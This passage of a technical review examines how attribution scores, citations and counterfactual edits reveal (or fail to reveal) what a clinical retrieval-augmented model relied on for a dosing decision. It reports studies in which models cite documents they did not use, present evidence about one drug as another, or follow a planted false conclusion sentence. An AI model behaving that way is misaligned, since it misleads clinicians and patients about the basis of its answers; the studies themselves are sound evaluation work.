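Suppose again that case C stays in the context and only the guideline passages are tested. The leave-one-out sums are 0.05 with both passages, 0.03 with B only, 0.02 with A only and 0 with neither. The actual probabilities are 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.20. Both sets of numbers rank the four combinations in the same order, so the LDS is 1, even though the scores predict that deleting both passages would lower the log-probability by 0.05 nats and the actual fall is 1.50. A high LDS is good evidence that a method can rank combinations of evidence, but a display that shows amounts, such as "these passages raised the log-probability by 1.50", needs a separate comparison of predicted and actual falls.

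With only 32 deletions per answer, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradients and similarity of meaning on both measures. The tests covered two small models and three datasets of encyclopaedia questions and news summaries.

### Finding planted evidence

Researchers can also create an answer key by planting a fact in a long text, asking a question that depends on it, and checking whether the method scores the planted sentence highly. Liang and colleagues planted facts among distracting text and counted the share of their tokens that each method placed in its top tenth. Results for Qwen3-8B fell sharply when a question asked for more facts:

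| Facts requested | Direct perturbation | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.1% | 46.3% | 67.2% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 39.6% | 47.2% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 7.7% | 13.6% |

Picking a tenth of the tokens at random would find about 10% of the evidence, so with eight facts only DeltaTrace did better than chance, and only slightly. Part of the drop may come from the fixed limit of a tenth, since eight facts take up more of that space than two. Even so, a display that highlighted a tenth of a long patient history could miss most of the findings behind a complicated care plan.

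Planted-evidence tests and deletion curves can rank methods differently. On the questions that asked for eight facts, FlashTrace found less of the evidence than DeltaTrace but had the better deletion score. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, AttnLRP found the complete set of supporting facts most often of the seven methods but had the worst deletion score. The answer key contains the text a person would need to answer the question. This differs from the text the model needed, which determines the deletion curve, whenever the model can answer without some of the facts.

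A planted fact should therefore be something the model can't already know. The apixaban rule would be a poor choice because the model may have learned it in training. A hospital could instead plant a made-up dosing rule for a made-up drug, repeat it in a second document, and add a misleading case like case C.

### When deletion produces unnatural text

Deleting tokens leaves unnatural text, so removing almost any of them can lower the probability of the answer and make highlights look faithful when they aren't. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) addresses this by comparing the highlighted tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. It runs the test both by deleting tokens and by replacing them with tokens from other examples.

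In their illustration, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" lowers the probability to 0.72, and these two words do better than 92% of the random sets. Replacing the other words instead lowers it to 0.61, and the two words do better than only 68%. The same highlighted words therefore look more faithful when the software deletes the other words than when it replaces them.

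Across seven small models and four text-classification tasks, deleting tokens rather than replacing them could change whether attribution scores beat random tokens. The gap was largest for attention scores from Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where they beat random tokens 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Deletion usually gave better results on short texts and replacement usually did on long film reviews, so neither method was consistently stricter.

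In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method, the highlighted tokens beat random ones less than half the time in deletion tests. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often scored words like "a" at the start of a sentence above the words that carried the meaning. A raw deletion score can hide such failures. When Basu and Chakraborty applied the same approach to steps of written reasoning, one model's selected steps on the MedQA medical exam questions had a raw score of 0.79 but beat random steps only 21% of the time.

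Replacing a passage can also distort the result. If the software replaced passage A with a passage about another anticoagulant, the text would read naturally but might contain a competing dose. Basu and Chakraborty recommend treating disagreement between the two tests as real uncertainty about the highlight.

### Dense and sparse scores

Some attribution methods give a few tokens high scores and the rest almost nothing, while others spread moderate scores over the whole text. Huang and Chan found that this difference alone can determine the result of two common tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, 2026). Decoder-only models write text one token at a time, and they include all the models that write recommendations in the examples here.

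The Soft-NS and Soft-NC tests use attribution scores between 0 and 1 as probabilities, to avoid the all-or-nothing deletions that produce unnatural input. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, sets the embeddings of the others to zero, and measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the originals. Soft-NC tends to remove the high-scoring tokens instead, and measures how far the next-token probabilities move.

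Soft-NS is flawed because it keeps more text for methods with higher average scores, which gives the model more information. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept an expected 80 tokens, compared with 8 to 21 for the established methods. Random scores also got a better Soft-NS, 0.132 compared with 0.089 for the best of those methods.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

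(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and sᵢ is the score of token i. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. For a target average of 0.70, α is 0.5, which changes the scores to 0.90 and 0.50. The scores stay in the same order, and every method keeps the same expected amount of text. The team repeated the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and averaged the results over five datasets.

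With this correction, random scores came last on the Soft-NS test for both main models, as they should. On Soft-NC, random scores still beat three established methods with Llama, including attention, and two with Mistral, another small open model. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half the text. Huang and Chan write that this could mean the model needs a lot of surrounding text, or that the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. The second explanation would be a serious problem for a clinical display that highlights only a few words.

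No method was clearly best on Soft-NS, while Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average Soft-NC on both models. They chose how many layers it uses separately for each dataset and model, based on its results on these same tests, which gave it an advantage. The correction also leaves the input unnatural, because a zeroed embedding doesn't correspond to any word. Pramanik and colleagues ranked HETA with the uncorrected tests, so differences in density may have contributed to its lead.

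### Tests that favour removal-based methods

Most of these tests remove text, so they favour methods that do the same to compute their scores. Leave-one-out always has the largest possible top-1 drop because it removes each piece in turn and picks the one that causes the largest drop. ContextCite fits its scores to random deletions, and the LDS tests them on random deletions. AT2 uses attention, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it to predict the effects of deletions and tested it with deletions too. DeltaTrace masks text with end-of-sequence tokens, and so does Liang and colleagues' deletion test.

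Huang and Chan make a similar point about Value Zeroing, which zeroes one token at a time and measures the effect. In theory, it should do best on any test based on the change in the answer's probability, so they counted how often the model's answer flipped instead. Value Zeroing still had the best average deletion result with Llama and the second best with Mistral.

This advantage is reasonable if the scores are meant to show what would happen without a passage. A clinician may want to know, for instance, whether the system would have recommended another dose if the search had missed passage A. The tests are less suitable for judging claims about the steps inside the model, because a method that traced those steps accurately could score lower than one that only predicted the effects of deletions well.

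### How far methods disagree on medical text

Zhou and colleagues compared explanations of a classifier that labels medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. They used 200 studies, containing 80,901 tokens, and deliberately included many that were difficult for the classifier. The explanations came from SHAP, integrated gradients and two versions of a procedure using GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model released in 2024.

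GPT-4o could mask tokens, measure how the classifier's probability changed, and choose further combinations to mask over ten rounds. It then gave every token a score. The procedure had two versions, one that included the tokens themselves and one that gave only their positions.

Zhou and colleagues adapted AOPC to count both the fall in probability after masking tokens with positive scores and the rise after masking tokens with negative scores. The correlations compare the scores that two methods gave the same tokens.

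| Method | AOPC | Correlation with SHAP | Correlation with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | – | 0.367 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.367 | – |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | −0.031 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.032 |

GPT-4o's scores were close to useless. Both versions scored "pilot" as a sign of rigour, contrary to the appraisal criteria and the other methods. The procedure also cost about a dollar per study. This result comes from one older model and one set of prompts, but it is a reason to test a language model's own scores for how much each word mattered before accepting them.

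SHAP and integrated gradients had very similar AOPC results, so the test gives a developer almost no reason to prefer either. But their attribution scores correlate only moderately, so the two methods could show a clinician quite different highlights for the same study. SHAP was slightly better at finding words that counted against rigour, and integrated gradients at finding words that counted for it.

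Some of the disagreement may come from the baseline that Zhou and colleagues used for integrated gradients, a sequence of padding tokens. The classifier gave this meaningless input an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, well below the 41.5% of sampled studies that were rigorous, so the method may exaggerate the contribution of words that favour rigour. Zhou and colleagues consider both methods suitable for deployment. That seems reasonable for helping developers inspect the classifier, but a clinician who sees only one set of highlights could not tell how much they depended on the choice of method.

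### Stability

Highlights are also hard to trust if they change when nothing important has changed. A rise in the 82-year-old's creatinine from 1.1 to 1.2 mg/dL doesn't affect the apixaban dose, so it should barely affect the highlights. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) measured this stability for six attribution methods applied to a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from text generated from patient data.

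Relative input stability compares the change in an explanation with the change in the input, and relative output stability compares it with the change in the model's output. Lower values mean more stable explanations. The gradient-based methods scored about 5.6 on input stability and 16.9 on output stability, with little difference between patient groups or datasets. Feature ablation, which removes features one at a time, concentrated its scores on the fewest features but was less stable.

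Mamalakis and colleagues then trained a system to combine the explanations from all six methods into one. It scored 5.1 for input stability on patients with Alzheimer's disease. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the classifier's internal numbers as features that each tend to represent one concept, improved this to 1.6. The benefit was much smaller on a second dataset with three diagnoses, where scores ranged from 4.9 to 5.8.

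The system was trained to do well on the same stability measures, so the improvement partly reflects that training. A poor model can also produce stable explanations, and this classifier was right only 55% of the time on the second dataset. Sometimes the highlights should change after a small change in the input. For an 82-year-old who weighs 71 kg, the dose is 5 mg at a creatinine of 1.4 but 2.5 mg at 1.5, so an explanation that stayed the same across that threshold would be wrong.

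### Why sensible highlights are weak evidence

Mamalakis and colleagues also gave highlighted text to ChatGPT-5.1 and asked it to assess the text's clinical meaning. Without the sparse autoencoder, the highlights were concentrated on artefacts such as instruction counts, whereas with it they included cognitive symptoms and risk factors. The team took this as evidence of greater reliability. But if the classifier did rely on the artefacts, the highlights produced without the autoencoder were more faithful, even though they looked worse.

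Clinicians' approval has the same limitation. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) has assessors rate how well an explainable AI system's explanation fits a clinician's own understanding of the case. The rating is useful for designing a display, but it measures only plausibility. Foppen et al. relied on a similar match to support their scores for breast cancer cases.

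Two versions of the dosing model show why this isn't enough. One correctly reduces the dose only when the patient meets two criteria, while the other wrongly reduces it when the patient meets one. Both give "2.5 mg" a log-probability 1.50 nats higher for the 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg than for a 50-year-old who weighs 71 kg, and in both, age and weight each get a Shapley value of 0.75. The highlights are identical and clinically sensible, and both doses are right. But the faulty model would also halve the dose for the 84-year-old in case C.

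The scores in that example are at least computed from the model, but software that highlighted every age, weight and dose without using the model would look equally convincing. Limited evidence also suggests that plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty compared highlights from three models with the words people had marked as important, using about 400 examples per model. How well the highlights matched those words was almost uncorrelated with how often they outperformed random tokens (correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04), although a sample of that size could miss a weak relationship.

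One reply is that clinicians' judgement is still valuable when the highlights look wrong. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), which proposes a framework for medical imaging, describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of a scan. A radiologist looking for a tumour would find a highlight on that text implausible, but the highlight would correctly expose the fault. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (2025) similarly treats plausibility as important but not essential in biomedicine, while it treats faithfulness as necessary.

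When Zhou and colleagues ranked all tokens, including those that appeared only once, the ones that SHAP and integrated gradients scored highest included years and study topics as well as terms for study design. A publication year isn't evidence of rigour, so the classifier may have learned a shortcut, or the scores may be misleading. A developer could investigate by changing only the year and running the classifier again. If the verdict changes, the highlight reflects a real fault in the classifier. If neither the verdict nor the probability changes, the attribution method is more likely to be at fault, unless the same clue appears elsewhere in the text.

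## What a high or low score says about the model's reasoning

Clinicians may infer more from an attribution score than it measures. Even when the software has calculated the score correctly, they may wrongly conclude from a faint highlight that the guideline played no part in a dose, or from a bright one that the model applied the guideline's rule.

### Low scores when the model already knows the answer

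Suppose a model learned the apixaban rule in training. With neither guideline passage in the context, it gives "2.5 mg" a log-probability of −0.15 (a probability of 0.86). With both passages, the log-probability rises to −0.10 (0.90). An attribution method can therefore divide only 0.05 nats between passages A and B, compared with 1.50 in the earlier examples. The passages are just as relevant as before, but they add little because the model had already learned the rule.

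A low score for passage A can therefore have several explanations, and a few extra runs can distinguish between some of them. The probabilities of "2.5 mg" in this table are invented.

| Why passage A scores low | Neither passage | A and B | B only | A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the rule from training | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Passage B repeats the rule | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
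| Passage A is irrelevant | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Deleting passage A from the full context has almost no effect in any row. Running the model with A alone shows whether A is redundant or irrelevant, and running it with neither passage shows whether the model needed a guideline at all. If the model didn't need one, the scores can't show whether A contains the rule, because the model would probably write 2.5 mg when given any harmless text, so someone has to read the passage to find out. A display that hid low-scoring passages could remove the text a clinician needs to check the dose.

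Trinh and colleagues studied this problem by controlling what models knew. They fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3) on cybersecurity documents, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters. Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any passages from 42.2% to 76.6%, and the smaller Qwen3 model's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models had clearly learned the material. The team then gave them 1,987 questions with six passages each, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning.

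Four attribution methods (ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley) ranked the passages for each model before and after fine-tuning. Agreement between rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 when rankings are identical. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the lowest results mean almost no agreement. Scores from the three methods that use log-probabilities also fell after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's scores, which come from internal vectors, changed only slightly.

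Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell whether each passage came from knowledge in the model's weights or from information available only in the context. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

These results don't necessarily mean that the methods calculate the wrong thing. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that contributes to an answer should get the same score whether or not the model already knows its content. But a deletion score measures how much the answer depends on the passage, and that dependence is weaker when the model has already learned the content. The lower score is accurate, but it doesn't mean the passage is irrelevant. The labelling test is also limited because its labels record which documents the team used for fine-tuning, not which source the model used for a particular answer. A model that has learned a fact may still take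 it from the retrieved passage, so even a perfect attribution method might not match the labels.

### Detecting the source from internal vectors

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell from the model's internal vectors whether an answer comes from the context or the weights. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) did this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, using examples in which only one source was available. They tested whether the model could recall names from Wikipedia passages without seeing the passages. If it could recall a name, they deleted every mention of it, so that the model had to rely on its weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in the passage for the model to read. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

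The main classifier takes a weighted average of the vectors from all the layers and draws a single linear boundary between the two sources. On new examples, its F1 was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some of the result but not most of it. Without further training, the main classifier was 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two other sets of questions. It scored lower, at 0.77 to 0.81, when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training, as a revised guideline might.

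One concern is that the classifier only detects whether the context contains a useful-looking passage. When Brink and colleagues paired facts the model had already learned with unrelated passages, the classifier still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights, which suggests it detects more than that. But when the unrelated passage contained the answer's exact words, the classifier's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex classifier's fell to 0.54, little better than guessing. The apixaban label could cause a similar error because it lists a 2.5 mg dose for hip and knee replacement patients. If the search returned that part of the label, the classifier might wrongly attribute the model's dose to it.

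When the model could have answered from either the context or its training, the classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. This figure is hard to check because nobody knows the right label for these answers. If it is roughly right, models usually use a passage even when they could answer without it, and a low deletion score doesn't mean the model ignored the passage. In the dosing example, the model might take "2.5 mg" from passage A when the passage is there and recall it from training when it isn't. The dose would be almost equally likely either way, so passage A would score close to zero despite being the source of the answer.

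Knowing whether the model relied on a retrieved passage or on knowledge stored in its weights could help predict mistakes. When the answer required stored knowledge but the model relied on an irrelevant passage, the risk of an error rose by up to about 70%. When the answer required the passage but the model relied on stored knowledge, the risk rose by about 30%. The model still made many errors when it used the right source.

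The classifier isn't ready to check doses, because Brink and colleagues excluded numbers and dates from its training examples. Each language model also needs its own classifier. Trinh and colleagues object that this approach can't distinguish between sources within the context, so it could show that a dose came from the retrieved text but not whether it came from passage A or case C. They did not include the classifier in their tests.

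### Correct citations that the model may not have used

Many RAG systems have the model write citations along with its answer. Even a correct citation may be a post-rationalisation, added after the model recalled a drug dose from training.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Most earlier work tested only for support.

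Their experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. Following Cohere's template, the model first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them. The team took short phrases that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens long, added each one to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" doesn't support a claim on its own, so if the model cited the altered document, that would suggest it was matching words after it had settled on an answer.

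When the team added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where it repeated the original statement. The figure was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% is how often the model cited a planted phrase in one type of document, not how often its ordinary citations were unfaithful. The document it had originally cited was still in the context, so the model may have taken its answer from there and cited the altered document as well. A relevant document about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" might also look like real support.

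The experiment also covers only one model from 2024. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats it with an added control and considers agents that learn to search through reinforcement learning. Such an agent can describe its searches accurately and still cite a document that its answer didn't depend on, so a sensible account of the search is not evidence that the citations are faithful.

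In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied either a document with the answer or an unrelated one with a similar structure. They then used activation patching, copying some of the model's internal numbers from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed the likelihood of starting a citation relative to ending the sentence.

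The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. The question was worded identically in both runs, but swapping the model's internal numbers at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The numbers at the answer itself weren't among the strongest influences. When the team amplified the citation-promoting components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with a negligible effect on the accuracy of its answers. Van Dort and Heuss argue that a model can produce citations through a separate process that runs alongside answering.

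A clinical system that used the same shortcut could cite any passage that names apixaban, including one about hip replacements. But these experiments tested one small model, mostly on questions about a single fact, so they don't show how often this happens in current clinical systems.

Deletion scores can help check citations. If the software deletes a cited passage, along with any others that repeat it, and the model is still just as likely to recommend the same dose, the recommendation didn't depend on that passage. The model may still have read it, so this doesn't show that the citation is false.

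### How a passage can influence the dose without justifying it

A high score doesn't always mean the answer needed the text. In Trinh and colleagues' tests on the larger Qwen3 model before fine-tuning, the three passages TracLLM ranked highest were enough to recover all the accuracy gained from the full context. But removing those three eliminated only 44% of the gain, because the other passages could partly replace them.

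A high score also doesn't show what the model did with the text. If "60 kg" in passage A is brightly highlighted, the model may have compared it with the patient's 58 kg and correctly counted a second criterion, or it may have treated any mention of a weight limit as a sign that the patient needs the lower dose. In both cases, deleting "60 kg" would make "2.5 mg" less likely.

The influential text may even be about the wrong drug. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) examines answers that present clinical evidence about one drug as if it were about another. Every claim in such an answer comes from a real document, so the answer can pass automated checks for invented facts, unsupported claims and fake citations. Under the conditions most likely to cause this error, 13 models made it at rates ranging from 8% to 87%. Models fine-tuned for medicine reached 86.7%, and Caruzzo and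 colleagues found that specialisation made the problem worse.

They also tested a deployed RAG system on 740 drug-disease pairs. The error rate was 7.8% overall and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. These figures are a better guide to everyday use than the rates from the adversarial tests, but they are still high for a clinical tool. Removing the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents eliminated this type of error, but the models invented claims instead.

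If the model took its dose from a passage about another anticoagulant, a perfect attribution method should give that passage a high score, and the score alone might not reveal the mistake. The clinician would notice only if the display showed the drug's name, which might be in a heading far from the highlighted sentence. A separate check of whether the evidence concerned the right drug worked much better, with 97.0% precision and 98.7% recall.

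Retrieved evidence can be accurate and about the right drug but still answer a different question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tests AI search agents for this problem. It rewrites a question so that the correct answer changes, then adds accurate documents about the rewritten question to the agent's library. An agent fails if it gives the answer from those documents to the original question. Case C is a clinical example, because its 5 mg dose is accurate but answers a different question, about a patient who weighs 71 kg.

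Some text influences a model only because it states a conclusion. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) covers 312 cases in which a genetic alteration causes resistance to a therapy. The researchers added one sentence that falsely presented a conclusion as the model's own. This raised the rate of strong recommendations for the resisted therapy from 6.3% to 55.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 18.7% to 66.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 2.6% to 3.9% for Claude Opus 5. For models that followed the sentence, an accurate attribution method should score it highly, although it contains no evidence about the patient. A similar sentence could enter a real system through an AI-written note in the patient's record.

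A model can also have the right evidence and reason badly from it. *Position: CARE-RAG* reports errors in answers about Written Exposure Therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, even when the model had authoritative guideline passages. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) describes a test of whether models could judge if clinical evidence supported a causal claim. All but one of the models scored at least 95% on questions about the necessary background knowledge, but average accuracy on the judgements was 49%. In one example, 8 of 20 wounds had healed by day 14, with no comparison group, and models drew different causal conclusions from this result. A highlight on "8 of 20" could look the same whichever conclusion the model reached.

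### Evidence that the search didn't find

Attribution software can score only the text in the context, so it couldn't reveal the missing warning about ketoconazole in the earlier example. An evaluation by 18 medical experts suggests that such gaps can be common. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 real patient questions and 100 detailed cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The system retrieved 16 passages for each question from sources that included PubMed, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. The experts made 80,502 judgements.

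They compared the passages with a list of statements that a correct answer must contain, and counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of them.

| Result for the 16 retrieved passages | All questions | Patient questions | Exam-style cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 22% | 28% | 15% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| Required statements that the passages supported | 33% | 40% | 26% |

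The results were worst for the exam-style cases, which are closer to real clinical decisions. Kim and colleagues suggest that details such as medical history and symptoms make the search harder. Retrieval worked much better in Lewis and colleagues' system for NICE guidelines. A hospital would therefore need to measure retrieval on its own library and clinicians' questions.

When none of the retrieved passages supported a required statement, GPT-4o's answers still included it 62.1% of the time, and Llama's did 44.8% of the time. These statements presumably came from the question and the knowledge in the models' weights. An attribution method would still score the retrieved passages, even though none of them supported these statements.

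The citations had similar problems. Only 41% of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited only 49% of the relevant passages available. The figures for Llama were 43% and 28%. More than a third of Llama's references weren't among the retrieved passages at all, and the team could not verify 77% of those.

GPT-4o's statements were correct 97.1% of the time when they cited relevant passages and 95.2% of the time when they cited irrelevant ones. The difference may be small because GPT-4o often based its statements on its training and attached passages to them, although Kim and colleagues did not test this. Llama's accuracy fell further, from 93.8% to 85.5%, which suggests that it depended more on the passages.

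Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse overall. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without any factual error fell by 6 percentage points. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle irrelevant passages better, but they still can't use passages that weren't retrieved. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query raised Llama's accuracy on one set of medical questions by 12 percentage points compared with no retrieval.

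Kim and colleagues could find the gaps because they had a list of what each answer should contain. A clinician with a new patient has no such list, but a hospital could write one in advance for common decisions. The list for apixaban might include the dosing rule, kidney function and interacting drugs. The software could then warn the clinician if the search returned nothing on one of them.

### Changing the facts to test the reasoning

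Checking whether the model applied the dosing rule requires a different kind of test. The simplest is to change a fact that should affect the dose, run the system again, and check whether the dose changes correctly. If the patient weighs 68 kg instead of 58 kg, only the age criterion still applies, so the dose should rise to 5 mg. Deleting "58 kg" is less informative, because the rule doesn't give a clear dose when the weight is missing.

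The table shows how three hypothetical models would respond when creatinine stays at 1.1 mg/dL. One applies the rule correctly, one reduces the dose if the patient meets any single criterion, and one uses only age.

| Patient | Correct rule | Any single criterion | Age only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 years old, 58 kg (original) | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
| 82 years old, 68 kg | 5 mg | 2.5 mg | 2.5 mg |
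| 72 years old, 58 kg | 5 mg | 2.5 mg | 5 mg |

All three models give the right dose for the original patient. Changing the weight exposes both faulty models, and changing the age shows which fault each one has. The Shapley values in the previous section were identical for the first two models, so edits like these can detect errors that don't show up in attribution scores. To test the third criterion, a developer could raise the creatinine to 1.6 while keeping the weight at 68 kg, which would return the correct dose to 2.5 mg.

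Changes close to the limit are also important. A model that had learned a weight limit of 65 kg instead of 60 kg would pass the test at 68 kg, but would give the wrong dose to an 82-year-old who weighs 63 kg. A developer could catch this error by testing weights just above and below 60 kg.

A developer can test whether the model relies on the retrieved text by editing the guideline. Wallat and colleagues propose that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited document should make the model change its answer or base it on something else. They did not run this test. In the dosing example, a developer could change the weight limit from 60 kg to 50 kg in both guideline passages. A model that follows the passages would then write 5 mg, while one that uses the rule it learned in training would still write 2.5 mg. Changing only passage A would give an ambiguous result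 because passage B would still contain the original limit.

A model that always follows the edited text isn't necessarily safe. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, gave models altered medical evidence and found that they accepted it even when it was implausible or dangerous. A model must follow a changed guideline when the guideline has really been updated, but doing so is hazardous when the retrieved passage contains a typing error. Editing the patient's details avoids this conflict because the clinically correct dose changes too.

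These tests work with commercial models because they don't need log-probabilities or access to the model's internal numbers. The edited record has to be consistent. If the weight changes to 68 kg but the notes still describe the patient as underweight, the model may reasonably give a hedged answer. The system must also generate its reasoning again for each test, since the old reasoning would still contain "58 kg". Developers should repeat each test because a model may not give the same answer every time.

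### Following a fact through the model

A model that passes these tests behaves as if it applies the rule, at least for the patients in the test. The tests don't show how it reaches the dose. Activation patching could provide some of that information by comparing a run in which the patient weighs 58 kg with one in which the patient weighs 68 kg. Van Dort and Heuss's measure, adapted to this example, gives the share of the difference that a patch recovers:

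share recovered = (contrast after patching − contrast at 68 kg) / (contrast at 58 kg − contrast at 68 kg)

Suppose the contrast, again ln P("2.5 mg") − ln P("5 mg"), is 2.4 when the patient weighs 58 kg and −2.2 at 68 kg. The software takes the model's internal numbers in one layer, at the tokens that give the patient's weight, and copies them from the 58 kg run into the 68 kg run. The contrast in the 68 kg run rises from −2.2 to 1.2. The share recovered is (1.2 + 2.2) / (2.4 + 2.2), or about 0.74, so those numbers carry about three quarters of the effect of the patient's weight on the choice of dose.

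This would show where the model uses the weight, but not whether it counts criteria. To test that, a developer could take the model's internal values from a later point in its run on another patient, who qualifies for the lower dose because of age and creatinine, and copy them into the run on the 68 kg patient. If this changed the dose to 2.5 mg without changing how the model handled the weight itself, the model might internally represent "two criteria met", regardless of which two. That would be much better evidence of reasoning than a highlight on "60 kg".

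Patching results are rarely clear-cut. Van Dort and Heuss found that the decision to cite was spread over many components. Disrupting a single attention head could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring one component typically recovered only 10–30%. Patching also identifies which parts of the model matter without showing how they connect. When they amplified the same components on questions with several documents, the proportion of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative gain that still left the proportion very low.

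A dosing decision involves comparing numbers and combining criteria, so it would probably be harder to trace than how a model cites a single fact. Patching also requires an open-weight model. A hospital that uses a commercial one would have to change the facts and check the dose instead.

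## Turning scores and sources into something a clinician can check

Attribution software outputs a list of numbers, often one for every token in several thousand words of retrieved text. A developer has to turn that list into a screen that a clinician can read in a few seconds. Design choices that seem cosmetic can change what the clinician concludes, because the same scores can make a guideline look decisive on one screen and irrelevant on another. Citations, quotations and links to sources don't need scores, but they have their own weaknesses.

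### From tokens to phrases

The software first joins tokens into words. Passage A's "2.5" consists of three tokens, and if each had its own colour, a dark "2" might stand beside a pale "5". Methods such as Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeltaTrace produce scores that add up to the total effect, so the software can add the three tokens' scores. Leave-one-out scores don't add up this way, because deleting any one of the three tokens ruins the number. Each may get a high score for the same loss, and the sum would count that loss three times. The software should instead delete all of "2.5" at once.

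It then groups words into phrases. Suppose a method with additive scores gives the dosing rule in passage A a total of 0.75 nats, divided as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Phrase in passage A | Tokens | Total score | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "5 mg twice daily" | 4 | −0.10 | −0.025 |
| "reduced to 2.5 mg twice daily" | 8 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| "at least two of three criteria" | 6 | 0.12 | 0.020 |
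| "age 80 or more" | 4 | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| "weight 60 kg or less" | 5 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| "creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more" | 10 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Summing token scores favours long phrases, while averaging favours short ones. Here the weight criterion ranks above the age criterion by total and below it by average. This difference hardly matters, but averaging causes serious problems with whole sentences. The rule has 37 tokens and averages 0.02 nats per token, so a two-token heading with a total of 0.06 nats would average 0.03 and outrank it. Totals are usually better for additive scores because they can still be read as changes in log-probability.

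A threshold determines which phrases are coloured. A threshold of 0.10 nats, a change of about a tenth in the probability of the dose, would leave the creatinine criterion uncoloured. That accurately reflects its small effect, but the clinician needs to see all three criteria to check that the patient meets two. Software should therefore show the full sentence and colour phrases within it. Highlighting a fixed number of phrases, such as the top five, is riskier because the software would colour five phrases even if none had any real effect.

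### How a colour scale can exaggerate small contributions

The colour scale is probably the easiest way to mislead a clinician by accident. A simple scale divides every score by the largest one on the screen, so the highest-scoring text always gets the darkest colour. The table below applies this scale to two versions of the dosing example. In the first, the model relied on the guidelines, and passages A and B together raised the probability of "2.5 mg" from 0.20 to 0.90. In the second, the model had learned the rule in training, and the passages raised the probability only from 0.86 to 0.90. The scores are Shapley values, and the last two columns give the colour strength.

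| Passage | Score in nats | Scaled to the screen's maximum | Fixed scale (darkest at 1.5 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, guidelines needed | 0.745 | 99% | 50% |
| B, guidelines needed | 0.755 | 100% | 50% |
| A, rule already known | 0.02 | 67% | 1% |
| B, rule already known | 0.03 | 100% | 2% |

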